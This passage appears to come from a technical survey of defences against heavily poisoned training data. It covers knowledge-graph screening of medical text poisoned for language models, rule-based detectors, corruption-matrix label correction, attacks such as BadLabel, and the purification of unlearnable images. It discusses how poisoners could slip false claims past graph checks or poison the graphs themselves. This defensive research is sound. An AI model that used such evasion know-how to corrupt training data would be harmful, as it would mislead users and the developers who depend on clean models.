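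A triple's absence from the graph is weak evidence that a claim is false. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026), which also creates false triples by altering true ones, makes the same point. New findings are the most likely to be missing, and a treatment that doctors have abandoned may still be listed.

Other false statements do not fit into a triple. Alber and colleagues' instructions to GPT-3.5 suggested downplaying the risks of a procedure. A sentence such as "this drug almost never causes bleeding" could match the true triple "drug, may cause, bleeding" and pass. Wrong doses and misleading emphasis are hard to catch for the same reason. The biased text of Draganov and colleagues is too, because an individual answer can be entirely correct.

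### From screening outputs to cleaning training text

Alber and colleagues present their method as a screen for model outputs. It leaves the training set and the model poisoned, so the screen has to check everything the model writes. A defender could run the same check on training passages before training. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) lists graph validation among the ways to clean training data. It recommends specifying the graph, the rules for matching entities and relations, and the rule for rejecting a claim, so that others can reproduce the result.

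A knowledge-graph filter has an advantage over an outlier filter when most of the data is bad. It compares each passage with a fixed graph, so its result for that passage does not depend on how many others are poisoned. The following table gives estimates of its performance, assuming it has the same error rates on training text as in Alber and colleagues' test.

| Harmful share before | Passages removed | Harmful share of what remains |
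|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 74% | 16% |
| 80% | 85% | 43% |
| 90% | 88% | 63% |

The filter would discard more than half of a mostly good dataset at 1% contamination, and at 90% most of what remained would still be harmful. Running it again would not help much, because it would check the same claims against the same graph and get mostly the same results. A second filter would have to use different evidence, such as a trusted set.

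The real error rates could be lower or higher. Current language models would probably extract claims more accurately than GPT-4 did. In the test, having people extract the claims raised accuracy on passages from 78.1% to 85.5%, although the figures imply that the mix of harmful and harmless passages also changed. But a poisoner who knows which graph the defender uses could write false text whose extractable claims all match the graph.

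Recent work on graphs and training data mostly deals with ordinary errors. *Kastor* (2025) describes how to train small language models to extract facts, using Wikipedia abstracts paired with facts from DBpedia, a graph derived from Wikipedia. Before training, a program checks the graph against the text by looking for each fact in the matching abstract. This removed 40% of the entities, because none of their stored facts could be found in their abstracts.

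*Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses rules to remove questionable facts from DBpedia itself. Up to 98% of the facts that pass are correct, but the rules also discard about a quarter of the correct facts. In *Adjudicator* (2025), which is closer to label repair, several language-model agents use a knowledge graph to correct wrong labels. It targets errors that a classifier's own probabilities do not reveal, such as those that require knowledge of the outside world to detect.

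These projects show that checking data against a graph is practical on a large scale, but they provide little evidence about deliberate or heavy poisoning.

### Logical rules

A rule such as "every stop sign is an octagon" can connect a label to something that a separate program can check in the image. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) combines a main classifier with detectors for shapes and other features of road signs. The pipeline uses permissive rules, in which a feature is enough to establish the label (a sign with the word "STOP" on it is a stop sign), and preventative rules, in which the label requires a feature (a stop sign must be an octagon).

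For each possible answer o, the method adds up the weights of everything that is consistent with it:

score(o) = b(o) + w·[main classifier says o] + Σ wᵢ·[rule i holds for o].

Each bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. Each answer o has a constant b(o), and its probability is proportional to exp(score(o)). The weights come from labelled examples.

Suppose the main classifier has a weight of 2, the octagon rule has a weight of 3, and the constants are zero. If the classifier reports a stop sign but the detector finds no octagon, "stop sign" scores 2 and "not a stop sign" scores 3, so the probability of a stop sign is 27%. If the detector does find an octagon, both answers are consistent with the rule, and the probability is 88%, the same as without the rule. A preventative rule can therefore only lower a label's probability.

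Gürel and colleagues prove a simple guarantee for an extreme case in which the main classifier is always right on normal images and always wrong on attacked ones. There are n rules of each kind, and the two answers are equally common. Each detector gives its informative signal with probability t when it should and f when it should not. Accuracy is then at least

1 − exp(−2n(t − f)²).

With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, this is 97% for five rules of each kind but only 51% for one of each. The proof assumes that the detectors' errors are independent given the true label. If five detectors learned from the same poisoned images, they could fail together and help little more than one would.

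In the experiments, physical attacks on stop signs, such as stickers, reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 5%. Adding the rules raised it to 87.5%, while accuracy on unaltered signs stayed at 100%. Judging by the percentages, this test probably used about 40 images. Against faint perturbations of moderate strength, the rules raised accuracy from 43% to 72% but reduced accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 98.3%. The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the main classifier but did not target the shape detectors directly, which favours the method.

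Related work extends the approach to guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter the prediction. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) analyses how hard it is to verify such guarantees when a reasoning step follows the learned models. *CARE* (2022) draws rules from more varied sources, including lists of each animal's attributes and the hierarchy of animal categories in WordNet, a database of word meanings. It reports much stronger guarantees than earlier methods.

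All of these methods defend a trained model against altered inputs. To apply them to a poisoned training set, a defender would check each labelled image against the rules and remove, for example, every image labelled "stop sign" that has no octagon. Whether an image is removed would again not depend on how much of the set is poisoned. But the defender would have to train the detectors on data the poisoner could not reach and set the weights using trusted examples.

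The rules would also miss any wrong label that is consistent with them. For example, speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 have the same shape, so a shape rule would not catch swapped labels, and only a detector that reads the number could.

### Relations learned from the untrusted data

Where no suitable graph exists, a program can estimate relations from the training images themselves. In *Relation Modeling and Distillation for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first train a network without labels by teaching it to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image. They then measure how strongly the representations of different images correlate. When they train the final classifier on the noisy labels, they penalise it if its representations have a different pattern of correlations.

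On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, the effect depended on the kind of error and on the training loss.

| Label errors (40%) | Ordinary loss | With relations | Noise-resistant loss | With relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over other classes | 62.1% | 71.0% | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Moved to a similar class | 76.5% | 77.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| Moved to the neighbouring class | 56.6% | 58.8% | 80.4% | 81.6% |

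The 8.9-point gain for evenly spread errors almost disappears with a loss designed for noisy labels. The method also needs careful tuning. On CIFAR-100, one penalty setting that worked well with the ordinary loss reduced accuracy to 1%, the same as guessing, with the loss designed for noisy labels.

Wrong labels cannot distort these relations, because the first network doesn't use the labels. But the relations come from the untrusted images, so they are not independent evidence about those images. If every image in a class carries the same faint perturbation, the network may group the images by that perturbation. Even correct groups don't come with class names. If most of the labels in a group give the same wrong class, correcting them requires trusted examples or outside knowledge.

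### When the graph itself is poisoned

The same problem affects knowledge graphs that programs build from published text. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a false paper could promote a drug as a treatment for a disease. They built a graph from the abstracts of 3.8 million medical papers and ranked drugs by their apparent relevance to each disease. For 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs they tested, adding one machine-written abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

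A single abstract can have this effect because few papers mention any particular drug and disease together. The program that builds the graph takes a majority vote when papers disagree about how two things are related, but if only one paper relates them, the program accepts that paper's claim. Yang and colleagues found that rare and new drugs were easier to promote. Graphs built from preprints were generally easier to poison than graphs of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers.

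Graphs that language models build from documents are also fragile. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports an attack that changed 48 of 94,496 words and produced the attacker's chosen answers 93.1% of the time. A second attack changed 60 of 134,072 words and reduced answer accuracy from 95% to 50%.

A false link in the knowledge graph can raise a drug's rank, and it also lets matching false claims pass when a defender uses the graph to screen training text. The false paper behind the link may itself be in the training set. The graph that Alber and colleagues used comes from PubMed, and so does most of the medical content in the Pile, the public text collection they analysed. Poison that reached PubMed could therefore corrupt both the training text and the graph used to check it.

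Yang and colleagues found that a strict filter for suspicious links in the graph greatly weakened the attack but also removed many real links. When they used GPT-4 to look for false papers instead, 78.2% of the false papers passed even a strict version of the check. A defender can reduce the risk by using a copy of the graph from before the attack and by accepting a link only if several unrelated sources support it. Both precautions leave more true facts out of the graph, so the screen would also reject more clean text.

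## Estimating how labels were corrupted and correcting for it

Trusted teachers and knowledge graphs help a defender check each label. The wrong labels can also be informative. If someone has relabelled most cats as "dog", the label "dog" is a sign that a picture may show a cat. To use this information, the defender has to estimate how often each class received each label.

The estimates go into a corruption matrix C, which has one row for each true class and one column for each label. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of class i has the label j, so each row adds up to 1.

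### Why the pattern matters more than the amount

Suppose a dataset contains cats and dogs, and 80% of the labels in each class are flipped at random.

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 20% | 80% |
| Dog | 80% | 20% |

In a group of similar pictures, 74% have the label "dog". If p is the share of cats in the group, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.74, so p = 0.9. For any flip rate f, the solution is

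p = (share labelled "dog" − (1 − f)) / (2f − 1).

The observed share varies by chance, and dividing by 2f − 1 magnifies that variation.

| Labels flipped | Chance error multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 1.7 |
| 45% | 10 |
| 50% | no solution |
| 55% | 10 |
| 80% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 1 |

Labels that are 80% wrong are as useful as labels that are 20% wrong, because the defender can reverse them, and reversing labels that are all wrong makes them all correct. The defender needs a few trusted examples, though, to tell a flip rate of 80% from one of 20%. At a flip rate of 50%, half of the pictures in every group are labeled "dog" whatever the group contains, so the two rows of the matrix are identical and it has no inverse.

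With more classes, the fraction of wrong labels is an even poorer guide to whether the corruption can be reversed. Moving every label one place along the list of classes makes them all wrong but is reversible. Labeling every cat "dog" in a balanced ten-class set makes only 10% of the labels wrong, but no calculation on the labels can then separate the cats from the dogs.

### Training through the matrix

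*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to use a known matrix in training. Forward correction passes the network's predictions through the matrix before comparing them with the given labels. Backward correction instead multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix.

In the example above, suppose the network gives a picture a 90% chance of showing a cat. Forward correction uses the matrix to convert this into a 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% chance of the label "dog". If the given label is "dog", the loss is −log 0.74, or 0.30. Had the network been 90% sure of a dog, the same label would have had a 26% chance and the loss would have been 1.35. Because the loss is lower when the network favors "cat", the label "dog" trains it to answer "cat".

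Patrini and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and either correction, the best network for the corrupted labels is also the best network for clean ones. The proof requires that the matrix be invertible and that the chance of each error depend only on the true class.

They tested this by moving 60% of the labels in each affected class to one similar class. The affected classes were half of those in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and all of those in CIFAR-100. The table gives test accuracy.

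| Dataset | Clean labels | No correction | Forward, known matrix | Forward, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9% | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

With the true matrix, forward correction undid nearly all of the damage. Backward correction was usually worse and reached only 36.8% on CIFAR-100, perhaps because inverting the matrix causes numerical problems.

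The last column shows that the hard part is estimating the matrix without trusted data. Patrini and colleagues' estimator first trains a network on the corrupted labels. For each label, it finds the image that the network most confidently gives that label, assumes the image really belongs to that class, and uses the network's predictions for it as that class's row of the matrix. On CIFAR-100, the corruption gave the label "dolphin" to 60% of the beavers, while only 40% of the dolphins kept it. The image with the highest "dolphin" score is therefore probably a beaver, and the estimator fills the dolphin row with the network's predictions for a beaver.

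### Gold Loss Correction

Trusted examples solve this problem because someone has checked which images show dolphins. Hendrycks and colleagues use them in a method called Gold Loss Correction, or GLC:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data with the labels as given. It learns to predict the label an image would receive, right or wrong.
2. Run this network on the trusted examples of each class and average its predicted probabilities. The average for class i becomes row i of the estimated matrix.
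3. Train a new network on all the data. For trusted examples, compare its predictions directly with the checked labels. For untrusted examples, pass the predictions through the matrix first, as in forward correction.
4. Discard the matrix and use the new network's own predictions.

If the first network gives two trusted cats a 75% and an 85% chance of the label "dog", averaging these probabilities makes the cat row 20% "cat" and 80% "dog". The averaging matters because "dog" is the more likely label for both cats, so counting only the network's top choices would give 0% and 100%.

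The trusted images don't need original labels, because the first network predicts what those labels would have been. These images can therefore come from outside the untrusted set if they resemble it.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GLC with 5%, 10% and 25% of the data trusted, at eleven corruption strengths from 0 to 1. Uniform corruption of strength m replaces a label with a random one with probability m. Flip corruption changes a share m of each class's labels to one other class. On CIFAR-100, they also tried changing labels at random within groups of similar classes. They measured the area under the curve of test error against strength, which is roughly the average error in per cent over all strengths. The table averages this area over the types of corruption and the trusted shares.

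| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| GLC | 6.9 | 30.2 |
| GLC, counting top choices only | 14.2 | 37.5 |
| Distillation | 19.9 | 62.9 |
| Forward correction without trusted data | 23.0 | 51.9 |
| Trusted data only | 29.4 | 67.3 |
| All data, no correction | 42.6 | 53.7 |

The results with 5% trusted data show where the advantage comes from.

| Dataset and corruption | No correction | Trusted only | Distillation | Forward | GLC |
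|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, uniform | 12.9 | 37.6 | 42.1 | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| MNIST, flip | 50.1 | 37.6 | 46.5 | 51.7 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 31.9 | 39.6 | 29.7 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, flip | 53.3 | 39.6 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 48.8 | 82.4 | 87.5 | 47.7 | 42.4 |
| CIFAR-100, flip | 62.1 | 82.4 | 87.1 | 61.6 | 27.1 |

Without correction, flips did more damage than uniform corruption on all three datasets, but with GLC they did less, because a flip follows a pattern that the matrix can describe. On CIFAR-10 with uniform corruption, forward correction used no trusted data and did as well as GLC. The trusted examples made a large difference only for flips, where one wrong label can become more common than the right one.

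On CIFAR-100 and MNIST, distillation with 5% trusted data did worse than training on the trusted data alone. The teacher learns only from the trusted examples, and on CIFAR-100 there were just 25 per class. A network trained on them classified about 18% of test images correctly, so most of the soft labels it produced for the other 47,500 training images must have been wrong. The CIFAR-10 teacher had 250 examples per class and was right about 60% of the time, which was enough for distillation to help. On MNIST, an error of 37.6% is surprisingly high for 3,000 training digits, so the teacher may not have trained for long enough.

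GLC needs less trusted data because the trusted examples only have to fill in a table, which has 100 entries for ten classes, while a teacher has to learn what every class looks like. In tests on photographs of house numbers with 0.1% of the data trusted, GLC cut the average error under flips from 51.0 to 19.4. Under uniform corruption, the error fell only from 25.5 to 24.4. The estimates were also good enough for training, since using the true table instead improved the result by only one point on CIFAR-100 with flips and 5% trusted data.

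GLC's advantage was smaller when the errors depended on the image. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested labels from a barely trained network, which was wrong on 93% of CIFAR-100 images. With 5% trusted data, GLC had an error of 68.7%, against 71.1% with no correction. With 25%, distillation had a slightly lower error than GLC, at 39.7% against 40.8%.

### A poisoner who chooses which examples to mislabel

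Step 2 of GLC assumes conditional independence, meaning that for any given image, the label it received is independent of its true class. Hendrycks and colleagues prove that this always holds if each image can belong to only one class. A poisoner therefore cannot bias the averages by choosing which images to mislabel, provided the first network predicts the bad labels well.

Step 3 is the weak point because it applies the same row to every image of a class. Suppose a fifth of the cats and a fifth of the dogs are black, and a poisoner swaps the labels of all the other animals. The corruption matrix is the same as in the first table, so the correction reverses every label. This repairs the swapped labels but makes the model misclassify the black animals, whose labels were right. If the poisoner instead swaps only the labels of the black animals, the flip rate in the matrix is 20%. The correction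 then does nothing for them, because every black cat in the untrusted set is labeled "dog". In both cases the error is about 20%, whereas random flips at the same rates could have been almost fully corrected.

The new network also trains directly on the trusted examples, some of which show black animals with the right labels. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this lets GLC handle some label corruption that depends on the image, but a few trusted pictures have little influence against thousands of mislabelled ones. A defender can check for such corruption by estimating the matrix row separately for different parts of a class, such as black cats and other cats. If the rows differ widely, a single matrix is wrong. The check works only if the defender thinks of the right division and has enough trusted examples of each part.

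*BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) shows how damaging deliberately chosen wrong labels can be. The attack trains a network on the clean data and records which wrong label would cause the greatest loss for each image. It then changes the labels of the images with the most extreme scores. The wrong labels end up in clusters far from the boundaries between classes, and networks learn them before the right ones, the reverse of the usual order.

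They tested 11 defences, but not GLC. One was T-Revision, which estimates a corruption matrix from the bad labels alone. The table compares its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of ordinary training. Each score is the highest reached at any point in training, and a real defender could not identify that point without clean test data.

| How the wrong labels arise | Ordinary, 40% wrong | T-Revision, 40% wrong | Ordinary, 80% wrong | T-Revision, 80% wrong |
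|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 79.9% | 86.8% | 43.0% | 64.5% |
| Mostly near class boundaries | 78.9% | 78.5% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| Chosen by the attack | 58.8% | 57.2% | 17.8% | 14.9% |

The matrix helped only against random errors. A trusted set would make the matrix more accurate, but there would still be one matrix for all images, so GLC would probably fail here too. The defence that Zhang, Song and colleagues designed for this attack reached 86.7% with 40% of the labels wrong, but only 27.4% with 80% wrong.

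A defender also cannot easily recognise hostile labels by reading them. In the examples in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021), hostile annotators choose the label they expect to cause the most confusion, which is often the one honest annotators choose by mistake.

### Learning a weight for each example

In the same year as GLC, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, used a trusted set to judge each training example separately. At every training step, their method does the following:

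1. Take a batch of untrusted examples and calculate the gradient gᵢ of each one's loss, which determines how that example would change the network.
2. Calculate the average gradient g* of the loss on the trusted examples.
3. Give example i a weight proportional to gᵢ · g*, or zero if this product is negative. Scale the weights in the batch to add up to 1.
4. Update the network with the weighted examples.

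The product is positive if learning from the example would also reduce the loss on the trusted set. If three examples have products of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The extra calculations make training take about three times as long.

These weights can handle errors that don't fit in a matrix. A black cat labeled "dog" pulls the network away from the correct answer on trusted black cats, so its weight should fall even if the labels of other cats are correct. A selfie tagged "basketball" fits no row of the matrix, and its weight can also drop to zero.

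However, the method can only ignore wrong labels, while a matrix lets the network learn from them. If every label in the cat and dog dataset is flipped, GLC can recover everything, but this method has no good examples to weight. Ideally, all the weights would be zero and the network would learn nothing. In practice, a bad example may agree slightly with the trusted set by chance. If it is the only one in its batch that does, the scaling in step 3 gives it a weight of 1, and the network learns from it as if it were good. Negative weights would let the network learn from wrong labels, but Ren and colleagues rule them out because they tend to make training unstable.

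In their own tests, simpler methods gave much of the same benefit. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, learned weights gave 86.9% accuracy using 1,000 trusted images, random weights gave 86.1% using none, and ordinary training gave 68.0%. When the wrong labels all named the same class, random weights reached only 69.5%, while learned weights reached 86.7% with 100 trusted images. Stopping ordinary training early and then training briefly on the trusted images gave 85.2%.

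*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaced the separate weights with a small network that computes an example's weight from its loss. The trusted set determines how the network maps loss to weight, which makes the weights more stable during training. Shu, Xie and colleagues compared this method with the two earlier ones, using 1,000 trusted images.

| Dataset and corruption | No correction | Ren and colleagues | Meta-Weight-Net | GLC |
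|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 53.1% | 82.2% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 30.9% | 48.2% | 58.8% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% to two similar classes | 70.8% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% to two similar classes | 43.0% | 51.0% | 58.6% | 62.2% |

Learned weights beat the matrix when the errors were scattered but did worse when they followed a pattern. The matrix had a much larger advantage in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, which go up to a corruption strength of 1. On CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues' method had an average error of 70.0, compared with 30.2 for GLC and 54.4 with no correction. But its error rose with more trusted data, so the settings may not have suited it.

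Another weakness of Meta-Weight-Net is that it weights examples by their loss alone, so two examples with the same loss get the same weight. The BadLabel attack aims to make the losses of right and wrong labels indistinguishable. *CMW-Net* (2022) also uses the class to set the weight, but this would not separate a correctly labelled example from a mislabelled one with the same loss and class.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

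Learned example weights can also stop working partway through training. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for very wide networks, the weights of wrongly labelled examples first fall to zero and stay there while the network learns the trusted set. Once the loss on the trusted set is close to zero, its gradient no longer gives a useful signal. The weights of the wrongly labelled examples can then drift upwards, and the network may start to memorise those examples. The proof assumes that images of the same class already look similar to the network and images of different classes do not.

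They therefore replaced the gradient with a direct comparison, in which an example gains weight if the trusted images most similar to it have the same label. With 2,000 trusted images and half of the labels changed at random, this method reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 65.4% on CIFAR-100. FINE, an earlier method that needs no trusted images, reached 87.3% and 64.2%. The trusted set made a clear difference when 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were changed to a similar class. The new method then reached 73.2%, compared with 61.7% for FINE.

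On a version of CIFAR-10 with real human mistakes in about 40% of the labels, the same method reached 85.6%, about two points above the best earlier method in the comparison. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs labeled from the sellers' text, it reached 74.2%, compared with 73.7% for Meta-Weight-Net in 2019. GLC reached 80.7% in 2018, but it used 50,000 trusted images, and Patrini and colleagues had already reached 80.4% by training further on those images. On this dataset, a larger trusted set has improved accuracy far more than newer methods have.

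Researchers are also still working on estimating the matrix without trusted labels. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) selects a subset that appears clean, trains a model on it, and uses that model's predictions in place of the true labels. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, give what they believe is the first error bound for a limited number of examples. For each label, their method selects a group of images that almost all have that label and counts the other labels in the group. With probability 1 − δ, the error in each entry is at most

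2(r + e) / margin + √(2 log(K/δ) / m).

Here K is the number of classes, and m is the number of selected images. r is the smallest possible share of images from other classes in such a group, and e measures how far the actual selection falls short of the best one. The margin is how much more often the label appears on its own class than on any other class. With two classes, a flip rate of 20% gives a margin of 0.6, so the first term is 3.3 times (r + e). At 45% it is 20 times (r + e), and at 50% or more the guarantee does not apply. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that one widely used estimator reached the same limit in practice, with the error in the matrix growing sharply once more than half of the labels were wrong.

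The same benchmark found that matrix methods did much worse when errors depended on the image than when they were random. In theory, a general remedy that uses only the bad labels seems unlikely. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) concludes that learning from bad labels alone is impossible without further assumptions, and gives this as a reason to use clean examples. *Label Noise* (2024) proves that, in the worst case, training as if the labels were right is close to the best possible method.

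Trusted labels can get around these limits, but recent tests of them have used fairly light contamination. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues used at most 50% wrong labels in their main tests. For heavier contamination, the 2018 GLC experiments are still some of the best evidence, but in most of them the errors depended only on the class.

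## Restoring images when every example has been perturbed

Unlearnable examples already have correct labels, so correcting labels doesn't help. Their perturbations usually shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, in a pattern that reveals the class. The network learns this pattern instead of what the pictures show.

The simplest method adds the same random noise to every picture of a class. A more effective method, error-minimising noise, alternates between training a network on the perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations to lower the network's loss further. Once the loss is near zero, the network has almost nothing left to learn from the pictures themselves. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 images with this noise. The network classified 24% of clean test images correctly,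 compared with 94% after training on the original images.

The damage varies with the network and the task. With another perturbation, called autoregressive noise, ResNet-18 reached only 17%, but the much smaller LeNet-5 reached 73%, not far below its 81% with clean data. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) found that images made unlearnable for classification still worked well for tasks such as dividing a picture into regions, so a defender with a different task may not need to repair anything.

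### Protection or sabotage

Many people who make unlearnable examples are protecting their own pictures. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that one company took more than three billion facial images without permission to build a face-recognition system. Someone who perturbs a portrait before posting it wants the failure described above, and would see every repair in this section as an attack on that protection.

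Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that the owner must also choose a perturbation before releasing the picture, while anyone who copies it can wait for a better repair method. They find that researchers have tested most protections mainly against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) warn in *ECLIPSE* that an attacker could also use these perturbations to sabotage an organisation's internal data or the images that a web crawler collects. The repairs work equally well whether the perturbations were meant as sabotage or as protection against unwanted training. A hospital has good reason to restore its own scans if someone has tampered with them. But if a company finds perturbations in portraits it has scraped, the people in them probably do not want it to train on their faces, and cleaning the images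 does not give it their permission.

### Compression and greyscale

The repair that needs the least computation is Image Shortcut Squeezing, which Liu, Zhao and Larson introduced in 2023. It saves each training image as a low-quality JPEG or converts it to greyscale, and needs no clean data. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including perturbations that change from one pixel to the next. Converting to greyscale removes perturbations made of smooth patches of colour.

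Converting images to greyscale is therefore unreliable if the defender doesn't know the type of perturbation. In Wang, Hu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy to 88% against error-minimising noise, but accuracy stayed at 8% against a fine-grained perturbation called SEP. JPEG compression gave accuracies between 71% and 82% against all eight perturbations they tried.

JPEG also removes detail that the network could have used. When Zhu and colleagues compressed clean images too, accuracy fell to 88% at quality 30 and 79% at quality 6. Images with autoregressive noise also gave 88% at quality 30, so compression had apparently removed all of the harmful noise and caused the remaining loss. With another perturbation, NTGA, accuracy was still only 82% at quality 30.

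### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to turn noisy images back into clean ones. To repair a perturbed image x + δ, the defender first adds enough random noise to drown the perturbation:

noisy image = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · ε.

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and a smaller value of a means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation as well.

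If a is 0.9 and colour values run from −1 to 1, the perturbation is at most 0.06, while the noise is typically about 0.32. But if the perturbation is the same across a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, averaging over the patch cuts the noise to about 0.04 without shrinking the perturbation, which can then be larger than the noise. This helps explain why smooth perturbations are harder to remove this way than fine-grained ones.

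Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and perturbed images differ more, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same is true of any two distributions, including those of cat and dog pictures, so the theorem can't guarantee that some noise level removes the perturbation and keeps the picture.

The main difficulty is training the diffusion model, which needs clean images. According to Wang, Hu and colleagues, an early version called AVATAR assumed access to the whole clean training set, which would leave nothing to repair. Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, instead use a small collection of similar, unprotected pictures. These need no labels, and an owner who perturbs their own photographs cannot stop others from collecting similar unprotected ones. To avoid losing the picture's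 content, the method adds a modest amount of noise several times. It also steers each result towards the perturbed image, in both its pixels and the features a neural network extracts from it.

### ECLIPSE

ECLIPSE needs fewer clean images. For CIFAR-10 it uses 2,000, or 4% of the size of the training set, and works as follows:

1. Add four copies of the clean images to the original 2,000 and train a diffusion model on the result.
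2. Add a moderate amount of noise to each perturbed image and let the diffusion model remove it.
3. Convert each image to greyscale with a probability of 40%, to weaken any smooth colour pattern that remains.
4. Add a little more random noise to disrupt fine patterns, and train the classifier on the results with the original labels.

The clean images must come from the same distribution as the training data. They must also come from a source the poisoner could not reach, since inspectors miss most faint perturbations.

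The table gives average accuracy over the eight perturbations with ResNet-18.

| Repair | Clean images used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.3% |
| Added noise only | 0 | 46.9% |
| Greyscale only | 0 | 54.4% |
| Greyscale and added noise | 0 | 70.5% |
| JPEG compression | 0 | 79.3% |
| Diffusion only | 2,000 | 60.2% |
| Diffusion and greyscale | 2,000 | 74.7% |
| Diffusion and added noise | 2,000 | 78.8% |
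| Full ECLIPSE | 2,000 | 83.8% |

A network trained on the original clean images reached 95.0% accuracy, 11 points higher than ECLIPSE. When Wang, Hu and colleagues ran ECLIPSE on clean images, accuracy was 90.4%, so the repair itself accounts for roughly 4.5 points of the gap. What remains of the perturbations after repair probably accounts for most of the rest.

One of the eight perturbations, EFP, distorts the average because it targets a special kind of training and barely harms ordinary training, which reached 86.6% accuracy with no repair. ECLIPSE reduced this to 77.2%. Over the other seven perturbations, ECLIPSE raised average accuracy from 19% to 85%.

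Wang, Hu and colleagues do not report the most important comparison, the accuracy of a classifier trained only on the 2,000 clean images, which would show whether the perturbed set added anything. In the nearest comparable test, by Hendrycks and colleagues, a network trained on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images was about 60% accurate. If the result for 2,000 images is similar, the repaired images added more than 20 percentage points.

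The JPEG result supports this conclusion because the method uses no clean images, so its 79.3% must come entirely from the perturbed set. The clean images also added little, since ECLIPSE, which uses them, beat JPEG by only 4.5 points. On ImageNet's larger photographs, both methods reached about 60% over three perturbations. A defender who has 2,000 clean images might do better by labelling them and fine-tuning a network trained on the compressed set with them, but Wang, Hu and colleagues did not test this.

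More clean images did not always improve accuracy, which averaged 81.9% with 1,000 images, 83.8% with 2,000 and 80.8% with 4,000. The drop at 4,000 came mostly from SEP, where accuracy fell from 83% to 66%. A better diffusion model may restore more of the perturbation along with the picture. The default settings gave the best average in the tests of clean-set size, number of copies and noise level, so the 83.8% may be slightly optimistic.

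### Autoencoders with a limited information rate

A variational autoencoder squeezes an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, limit how much information the code can hold. Their basic training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · max(KL, target),

where x is the perturbed image and x̂ is the reconstruction. KL measures how far the distribution of codes departs from a standard normal distribution, and so how much information they carry. A low target forces the autoencoder to leave things out.

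Yu and colleagues give a reason why the autoencoder leaves out the perturbation first. Suppose a feature of the image has different averages in two classes, and let r be half the distance between those averages divided by the spread within each class. Keeping the feature then adds between ½ log₂(1 + r²) − 1 and ½ log₂(1 + r²) bits to the KL term. A perturbation with r = 10 adds between 2.3 and 3.3 bits, while a natural feature with r = 1 adds at most 0.5. An effective perturbation separates the classes sharply, so keeping it takes many bits. It is also faint, so dropping it adds little to the reconstruction error.

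The full method, D-VAE, adds a second decoder that estimates the perturbation. Perturbations tend to be similar within a class, so this decoder receives a learned code for the image's class. The defender trains the system on the perturbed images, subtracts the estimated perturbations, and trains it again on the result. After another subtraction, the defender uses the final reconstructions as the new training set.

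D-VAE needs no clean data, but it relies on correct labels. Yu and colleagues report about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84% for the best earlier methods. Too strict a limit also removes useful features, so the defender needs a few trusted examples to choose the limit.

### Changing the training instead of the images

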